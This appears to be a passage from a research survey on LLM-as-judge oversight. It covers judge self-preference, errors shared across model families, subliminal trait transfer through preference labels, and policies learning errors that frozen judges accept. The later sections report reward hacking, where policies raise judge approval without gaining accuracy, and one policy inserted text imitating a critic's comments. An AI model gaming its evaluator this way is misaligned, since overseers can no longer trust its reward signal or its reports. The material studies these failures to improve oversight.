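Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. A common origin can also make a judge too harsh on its own work. Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative self-bias, meaning it rated its own answers below equally good ones from other models. The effect was strongest for faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the source material. Human raters saw little difference between models on this criterion, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

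These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human ratings. If the ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression may count that part as self-bias. It can also count a general preference as self-bias. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, will seem to favour its own.

Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same responses. Their judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and none judged its own responses. Each compared responses from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If $P(j,c)$ is the share of comparisons that judge family $j$ awards to responses from family $c$, with ties counted as half, then the preference of family $f$ for itself is

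$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge awarded Qwen's responses 62.0% of their comparisons, while the other three judges awarded them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge awarded Yi's responses 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points.

A more obvious method, comparing how each judge rates its own family with how it rates the others, would exaggerate the bias of a strong family and hide that of a weak one, because it ignores differences in response quality. Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, and by this method Qwen's bias is 16 points and Yi's is slightly below zero.

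With the correct comparison, all four families favoured themselves, by 3.4 points (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma), averaging 6.7 points. On a subset of responses that two people had also compared, adding the human verdicts to the statistical model did not reduce the effect. Unlike Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the researchers found some family preference in Llama. In a repeat with smaller judges, however, the confidence interval for Llama reached zero.

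The average may be too low, because the judges often picked whichever response came first. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the researchers counted those as ties, which hides any preference the judge may have had. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the family preference was 21 points. But those pairs are not representative, because some judges were much more consistent than others.

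### When self-preference is only uncertainty

A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by taking cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competitor, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

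$$\Delta = s(\text{own}, \text{better}) - s(\text{other}, \text{better})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If a judge votes for its own inferior answer 35% of the time and for another model's inferior answer 30% of the time, only 5 points count as self-preference.

When four earlier studies were repeated with this control, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or preferred the other model's inferior answer. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but for other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often.

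The remaining self-preference was larger for some bigger models. On AlpacaEval questions, it was about zero for Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Three other models decided which answers were better, so errors they shared with the judges could affect these figures.

The control removes favouritism from the measurement, but it does not make the judge better at rejecting wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B still gave a third of its votes to its own wrong answers, and a policy trained on those votes would receive the same reward whether the cause was favouritism, uncertainty or a shared belief. The control can also hide shared mistakes. If the replacement answer contains the same error as the judge's own, the judge may accept both, and the difference between the votes will be zero.

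### Mistakes that models have in common

To measure shared mistakes, researchers have to compare models' answers with known correct ones. They also have to adjust for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA for multiple-choice questions:

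$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, $\kappa$ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models have a $\kappa$ of 0, and identical, fully confident models have a $\kappa$ of 1.

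Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge's marks therefore exceeded the multiple-choice scores by about 30 points for its relative and 16 for the unrelated model, although the change of format may account for part of both gaps.

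Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models improved more when their mistakes before training had been less similar to those of the smaller models. The researchers did not show that similarity caused either result, because it is hard to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

Choosing an unrelated judge is becoming a less effective remedy for shared errors, because more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found it on a leaderboard of 71 models, where agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company and rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Models from different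 companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine judges from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The two OpenAI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta judges' errors 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. However, the three most closely correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and different-family correlations was larger, at 0.109. Both gaps are imprecise because there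 were only two same-family pairs.

Kohli translates these correlations into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Some of the correlation could come from ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

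Some reported error correlations overstate how much models share false beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, because both errors would depend only on the outcome.

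*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model catches its own mistakes and those of related models. It used 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems with known answers. It measured a verifier's usefulness by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong answers (its false approval rate), about 82% of the accepted answers are correct, for a gain of 22 points. If the false approval rate is 60%, the gain falls to 9 points.

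Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Similarly, training Qwen models to reason raised the rate at which they approved their own wrong answers, but increased their gains from checking other families' answers.

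This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% of answers from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A model that corrects every mistake it can detect leaves only those it can't, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss them too. Its false approval rate can then rise even though it has become no worse at checking.

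### Reward models from the same pretraining run

These family comparisons do not isolate the effect of a shared base model, because models in the same family usually differ in size and so come from different base models. An older experiment with reward models comes closer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of Google's T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models of each size.

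All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. To compare them elsewhere, the researchers had one reward model choose the best of several responses and the others score its choice. At all three model sizes, reward models that shared the chooser's pretraining run gave the choice higher scores than those from other runs. Sharing a pretraining run therefore led reward models to overrate the same responses, even though they were fine-tuned with different random seeds.

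Shared errors made it less useful to average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, when the models came from the same pretraining run. On a summarisation task, the responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from separate runs reached 90%. The ensemble from one run therefore improved on the single model by less than half as much. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, but PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, also ranked the separately pretrained ensemble first on this task. On a dialogue task, PaLM 2's ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

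Separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. The individual reward models rewarded the same patterns, so averaging their scores did not help.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for their average reward, which still includes any error common to all the models. Replacing a judge has the same limit. A judge from another pretraining run may correct errors from the base model, but if it learned from the same preference data as the old judge, it is likely to keep the errors from that data.

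## Traits passed from judge to policy through scores alone

Besides sharing the policy's errors, a judge may give the policy a new trait through subliminal learning. This happens when a model acquires another model's trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. For example, if researchers tell one model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, a second model fine-tuned only on those numbers can start to name the cat as its favourite animal.

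In that experiment, the second model imitates text that the first one wrote, but a judge usually gives only labels or scores. If these are enough to pass on a trait, a judge can change the policy in ways unrelated to the quality of its responses, and reading the training text would not reveal the change.

### Subliminal learning from text

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 25,800 number sequences written by a copy of the same model that preferred cats. The fine-tuned model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible LoRA adapter, but 3% of the time when they trained all the weights.

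Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded from a similar difference in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. But Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights on 500,000 sequences also passes on the preference strongly. They suggest that the effect grows with anything that favours simple solutions, including penalties for moving away from the original weights.

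The effect is strongest when both models share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives the example of a preference for owls, which passes between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

On-policy distillation comes closer to judging because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for each token. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher and student shared a base model, and about 5,000 samples were enough for every student to give its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a control student did. But the teacher's feedback on every token carries far more information than a single verdict on a whole response.

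### One label for each pair

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reduced the feedback to a choice between two responses. They used Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and judge. The policy, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge then calculated the probability of each continuation twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved a certain animal, and once with a neutral system prompt. The preference score of continuation $y$ is

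$$\Delta s(y) = \log p_{\text{biased}}(y) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(y)$$

If the animal prompt makes a continuation twice as likely, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. The highest-scoring of the five continuations became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train the policy on up to 30,000 such pairs. They trained another copy with the labels swapped, and a control copy on pairs picked by the neutral judge. They then asked each model to choose its favourite of five animals, using 50 wordings of the question.

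The results below are shifts in preference for the judge's animal, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, the normal labels raised the preference and the swapped labels lowered it, as expected if the labels carry the trait. The panda labels had little effect. Magistrali and colleagues also tested models trained on text from an animal-loving teacher, and those models' preferences shifted by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. Labels alone had a larger effect than text for lions, a slightly smaller effect for cats and a much smaller effect for pandas.

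In a second round, the trained policies wrote new continuations for the judge to label. When the policy learned by imitating the chosen responses, the effect grew, with the total difference rising from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions and from 1.35 to 1.92 for pandas. Under DPO, the difference fell to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. The abstract mentions only the increase, which occurred under the method that initially had the weaker effect on cats and lions.

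Keeping the policy close to its starting point may not reduce trait transfer. Feng and colleagues studied a related method that uses much the same formula to select pairs from an existing preference dataset. The policy barely acquired the trait when DPO's $\beta$ was 0.02, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16, which ties the policy more tightly to the reference, made the transfer stronger.

### One score for each response

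Subtracting a neutral judge's score from the score of a judge with the trait isolates the trait by removing everything the two versions of the judge have in common. An ordinary judge's score still includes this common part. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that it makes up 96–99.6% of the judges' effect in their experiments. They tested whether the trait still reaches a policy trained with GRPO on the judge's full score.

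The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was the same model as its policy, but made to favor one animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 preference examples. The policy wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the list. Training lasted 80 steps, with eight responses to each prompt. Two policies, two ways of adding the trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 combinations, which the study calls cells.

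The animals came in pairs because training changes a policy's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. For every run with, say, a sloth-loving judge, there was a second run from the same starting weights and prompts with a lemur-loving judge. Let $B$ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy names the first animal, minus the same quantity for the second, averaged over 40 test items. If $\Delta B_1$ and $\Delta B_2$ are the changes in $B$ under the two judges, transfer is

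$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2)$$

In one cell, over its first eight pairs of runs, $B$ changed by an average of −0.59 under the sloth-loving judge and −0.77 under the lemur-loving one, so $S$ was about +0.09. Both policies moved toward lemurs, but the one trained under the sloth-loving judge moved less. A positive $S$ therefore shows that the judge's trait made a difference, but not that training increased the policy's preference for the judge's animal.

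Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the starting policy broke the format rules too often. They ran between 8 and 28 pairs of runs in each of the other 46. They found transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in 20 of these findings should be a false alarm. An eighteenth cell narrowly missed, at 5.6%. All 18 shifts were in the judge's direction, and six of them came from lists containing only numbers. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the cells, left only 10 cells, even at a looser 10% rate.

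Early in training, 13–18% of the lists in one of the strongest cells included words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which hint at a slug, one of the two animals in that cell. Excluding this cell did not change the other findings.

Repeating the runs mattered because chance differences between pairs of runs accounted for almost all the variation in $S$ within each pair of animals. A single pair of runs therefore gives very little information about a cell. The error margins that Magistrali and colleagues give for their models cover variation between questions, not between training runs, so the differences they report between animals may be partly due to chance.

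The average transfer in the 18 cells was 0.035. Because $S$ is half the difference between the two runs, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the runs by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.035}$, or about 1.07. If one policy were equally likely to name either animal, the other would name its judge's favourite about 52% of the time. Kim and Choi also sampled actual answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the choice of animal shifted toward the judge's favourite by less than one percentage point, and neither shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

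### How a score can change an unrelated preference

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

1. **Emission:** the trait affects the judge's scores.
2. **Absorption:** the affected scores favour responses that also move the policy's preference toward the trait.
3. **Transfer:** the shift in preference builds up over training.
4. **Behaviour:** the shift changes the policy's answers.

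Emission was clear in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Naming an animal in the judge's prompt also changed how much the judge favoured large numbers, but the change was unrelated to the animal's real size.

The judge kept most of these number preferences when it was told that it hated the animal. In three of the six cells tested, this judge still moved the policy toward the hated animal, compared with a policy whose judge was told it hated the other animal. The judge in these experiments may therefore pass on an association with a word more than an attitude toward the animal.

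Absorption depends on how the network's weights link the lists to the animals. The same weights produce both, so a change that makes one list more likely also slightly changes the probability of saying "elephant" or "tiger". The pull of a response $y$ on the preference is

$$k(y) = \nabla B \cdot \nabla \log p(y)$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. If the pull is positive, making the response more likely also raises $B$, which here means favouring elephants over tigers.

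GRPO weights each response by its advantage. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in preference under judge $z$ is therefore approximately

$$\Delta B_z \approx \eta \sum_i A_z(y_i)\,k(y_i)$$

where $A_z(y_i)$ is the advantage that judge $z$'s scores give to response $y_i$. At the first step the two policies are identical, so each response has the same pull in both. Subtracting one equation from the other and halving the result gives

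$$S \approx \eta \sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i) = \eta N\,\text{Cov}(d,k), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 - A_2)$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses and $d$ is half the difference between the two judges' advantages. The sum equals $N$ times the covariance because the advantages in each group average zero. One GRPO step therefore moves the trait only to the extent that the judges' disagreement over responses covaries with the pull of those responses.

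Suppose the policy writes four lists, and $d$ is +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, so the elephant-loving judge favours the first and third. Multiply each list's $d$ by its pull and add the results. If the pulls are 3, 1, 2 and 2, the sum is +0.2 and the policy moves toward elephants. If they are 1, 3, 2 and 2, the sum is −0.2 and the policy moves toward tigers, although the judge's scores are the same. If the pulls are all equal, the sum is zero and the policy moves toward neither.

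Also by this formula, the large common part of the scores does not hide the trait. If both judges favour short lists, both policies learn to write them, but that preference cancels in $d$, apart from a small effect of dividing by each judge's own standard deviation.

The formula is much less useful for forecasting. Across 35 cells, the starting correlation between $d$ and $k$, averaged over eight versions of each judge, predicted transfer moderately well ($r = 0.49$). But the cell with the largest positive starting correlation showed no detectable transfer. The starting correlation correctly predicted whether a cell would show transfer 57% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting no transfer.

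The main reason is that the pulls change as the policy trains. When Kim and Choi recalculated the gradient of $B$ at saved checkpoints and applied it to the weight changes that followed, they got the direction of the shift right in 59 of 60 intervals.

They also tried removing the trait from the reward in two cells by scoring every response with both judges and training both policies on the average. $S$ fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. Two runs with identical rewards should not differ on average, so this mainly confirms that the measurement is sound. Doubling the difference between the judges was a more demanding test, but the results were inconclusive. Transfer rose to 0.118 in the first cell and fell to 0.045 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant.

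### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi had Qwen judges score the Llama policy and Llama judges score the Qwen policy to test whether the judge has to be the same model as the policy. They kept the animals, the lists and the training recipe the same.

The new judges expressed the trait in their scores in 45 of 46 cells, about as strongly as before, but on different responses. On the same set of lists, the new judges' $d$ values were almost uncorrelated with those from the policy's own model. Each judge tended to favour lists linked to the animal in its own weights, and these links had little in common between the two models. In the formula, $d$ was still present but no longer lined up with $k$.

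Kim and Choi did not detect transfer in any of these cells. When they gave more weight to the more precisely measured cells, transfer averaged 0.002 (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005) with the other family's judges and 0.016 with the policy's own model as judge. The difference was clear with this weighting, but with equal weights its confidence interval just included zero. The results therefore rule out an effect of the original size but not a much smaller one.

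Sharing a model family with the policy was not enough for a judge to pass on its trait. Kim and Choi chose eight cells where a judge built on the policy's own model had passed on its trait, and repeated them with an 8-billion-parameter judge from each family. Neither judge produced an established effect in any cell. Some decline was likely by chance because the chosen cells had already shown transfer, but the average effect with the judge from the policy's own family was slightly negative. Using a larger judge from the same family may therefore prevent this kind of transfer, even though that judge probably shares many of the policy's factual errors.

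Using the same model for judge and policy was not sufficient either. In three cells, Kim and Choi fine-tuned new judges on comparisons that named both animals and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges came from the policy's own model and had learned the preference, but their scores reflected it less strongly and did not move the policy in the expected direction.

Preference pairs made from ordinary text can pass a trait between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a model with 1 billion parameters to select, from 740,000 pairs, the 25,000 that best fitted a prompt describing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). DPO on these pairs made models more sycophantic, including models other than the one that selected the pairs. Ordinary responses offer much more to select on than lists of numbers, and keeping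 only about 3% of the pairs is a far stronger filter than scoring everything the policy writes. An unrelated judge is therefore not a general safeguard against hidden traits in preference data.

### Written verdicts and realistic traits

Both studies used the judge's log-probabilities in their main experiments, but most judges in practice write a verdict or give a quality score. Kim and Choi's reward is closer to the one in Fu and colleagues' idealised loop, except that the probabilities come from a fixed, biased copy of the policy.

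Magistrali and colleagues also instructed a judge to state in words which of two responses best matched its "inner preferences". They compared policies trained on its choices with policies trained on the same choices swapped. When the judge's bias came only from a system prompt, the policy trained on the original choices had the stronger preference for the judge's animal on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

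They interpret this to mean that written verdicts resist the effect. However, 0% means that the policy trained on swapped labels preferred cats more on every question, which is a consistent effect in the wrong direction. The questions are rewordings of one another, so a chance difference between two training runs could affect all of them. A judge that got its preference from fine-tuning and also received the system prompt produced 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. Written verdicts may carry a trait in some cases, but these results do not establish that they do.

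Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order, and transfer hardly changed in the two conditions they tested. This suggests that a judge that only ranks responses could pass on a trait, provided that the trait affects its rankings. A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a ranking of eight responses, and nobody has shown that it would be enough to pass on a trait.

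The traits were also artificial. The experimenters chose them and told the judge in system prompts that it constantly thought about one animal. A real judge's incidental preferences may be much weaker when it is following a rubric. Kim and Choi did test more worrying traits by pairing judges told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers with judges told to value polite, gentle or neutral ones, but the policies still wrote only invented words or numbers.

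Six of these 12 cells showed transfer at the end of training, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The policy's description of its own manner, which the researchers estimated from its probabilities, shifted toward the judge's trait in three cells, by at most one percentage point. The policies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether these effects would be larger in the much bigger models that companies deploy.

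Longer training did not always strengthen the effect. Kim and Choi ran one cell for 160 steps at a constant learning rate, and transfer peaked at 0.100 around step 48, then fell to 0.018 by the end. The judge was frozen, so the policy could not reinforce the judge's trait.

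## How the policy learns to make errors the judge accepts

Training against a frozen judge tends to make the mistakes it accepts more common and the ones it rejects rarer, so the false approval rate can rise even though the judge's weights don't change. This doesn't require the policy to represent how the judge works, because the training updates reinforce whatever outputs the judge accepts.

### Which errors spread first

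Training can reinforce a mistake only if the policy makes it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of these two events to predict which mistake will spread first. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step and makes a certain mistake with probability $p$, and the judge accepts that mistake with probability $f$, the mistake's exposure is $Npf$, the expected number of times it is rewarded per step. With 256 responses per step, a mistake that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first mistake should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it occurs.

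Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tracked 14 kinds of degenerate answer, which contain no real mathematics but which some judges mark as correct. The original policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included some. At least one kind then spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind with the highest exposure before training spread first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6. Three control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results can therefore be used to predict which of several errors will spread first, but not how often a policy would find one unaided.

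The degenerate answers spread only when the problems were hard for the policy, and GRPO's advantage formula explains why. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question, all wrong, and the judge accepts one. That answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. Now suppose six of the eight answers to an easy question are right, and the judge accepts those six and one of the wrong ones. The accepted error gets only +0.38, the same as each right answer. A policy that is usually wrong therefore learns much faster from a false approval than one that is usually right.

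### Zhou's self-judging experiment

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far this can go in a self-rewarding loop. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge. Each iteration had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. It gives only a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its usual longer reasoning switched off.
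2. The same model, prompted as a strict grader without an answer key, scores each answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question form a DPO pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, using LoRA.

The held-out check was a program that compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions with an answer key. Over two iterations, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five iterations, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

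Because the judge was the model in training, it might simply have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by having the original model, with its weights frozen, grade answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, its false approval rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The policy gave about as many wrong answers as before, but more of them were of kinds that the original judge accepted. For Qwen3-4B, these accepted errors were shorter on average than the earlier ones, and cleanly laid out but arithmetically wrong.

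A control run shows that the judge's verdicts caused the change. When Zhou labeled the DPO pairs with the answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge–truth gap hardly changed. In the matching run with the judge's labels, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points with no gain in accuracy.

The policy does not always learn to make these errors. Zhou repeated the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The acceptance rate started at 65% and ended at 81%, 82% and 86% in three runs, but at 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. In the three affected runs, the false approval rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Many more answers also reached the length limit in those runs, so Gemma's answers grew longer, whereas Qwen's accepted errors grew shorter.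 The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B in both roles. At the start, the Llama judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, which left the policy few accepted errors to build on.

### What the gap is made of

The judge–truth gap depends on three quantities: the policy's accuracy $a$, the judge's false approval rate $f$, and its false rejection rate $m$, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $a(1-m)$ of all answers because they are right and it recognises them, and a share $(1-a)f$ although they are wrong. Adding the two shares and subtracting the accuracy gives

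$$\text{gap} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - am$$

For Qwen3-4B before training, accuracy $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In the run for which Zhou gives full figures, $f$ rose to 0.906, $m$ stayed at about 0.035 and accuracy was 0.202, which gives a gap of 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

The gap was 51 points before training and the loop added about 23, so more than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training. The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, which made it a poor guide for a policy that was wrong 79% of the time. The false approval rate shows the effect of training more clearly because it does not depend directly on how often the policy is wrong.

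The formula also limits the gap to at most $1-a$, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers and so $f$ cannot exceed 1. This bound holds by definition, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. The useful finding is that training brought the gap to 0.735, close to the maximum of about 0.80.

The judge's acceptance rate can't exceed the policy's accuracy by much when the policy is usually right. Qwen3-4B answered 84% of questions correctly on a variant of the same problems with its normal reasoning switched on, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the gap was −4 points, so the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

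A judge can miss most mistakes even when the gap is small. In the setting with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because only about 16% of the answers were wrong.

### The same failure with reasoning switched on

The largest gaps in Zhou's experiments came from a policy that was not allowed to reason at length. The same model, Qwen3-4B, solves 93% of the test problems when it can, so the judge was potentially much more capable than the policy it was grading. Developers would not normally restrict a policy this way, so it is important to know whether the failure also occurs when the policy can reason.

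Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies learned to make errors that a separate, frozen judge accepts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to solve GSM8K maths problems with written working. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to held-out questions rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. For the larger policy, acceptance rose from 69% to 90% and accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Most of the accepted errors were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip.

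Wang also trained both policies with a reward based on the true answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy's gain was too small to detect. This suggests that the judge had kept the larger policy from improving. The smaller policy might not have improved much under any reward in such short training, although the true-answer reward at least did not make it much worse.

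Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observed the same pattern in a much stronger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with reasoning on. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model from the same family. The reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. By 60% of the way through training, almost every response contained text that imitated a comment from the judge or a critic. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy learned to exploit it sooner.

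They slowed this down by having the policy also play a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed high for much longer after the peak. The critic needed a word limit because in early experiments without one, it won almost every time by writing at length.

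Choosing the judge's favourite from many responses is a form of optimisation, and it favours the judge's errors much as training does, even though the policy's weights don't change. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose among them as judge. As the number of candidates grew from one to 16, the judge–truth gap for the chosen program grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

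An earlier experiment found a similar effect within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge, revising college application essays five times in response to its own feedback. The judge's scores rose, while human readers' scores levelled off and then fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

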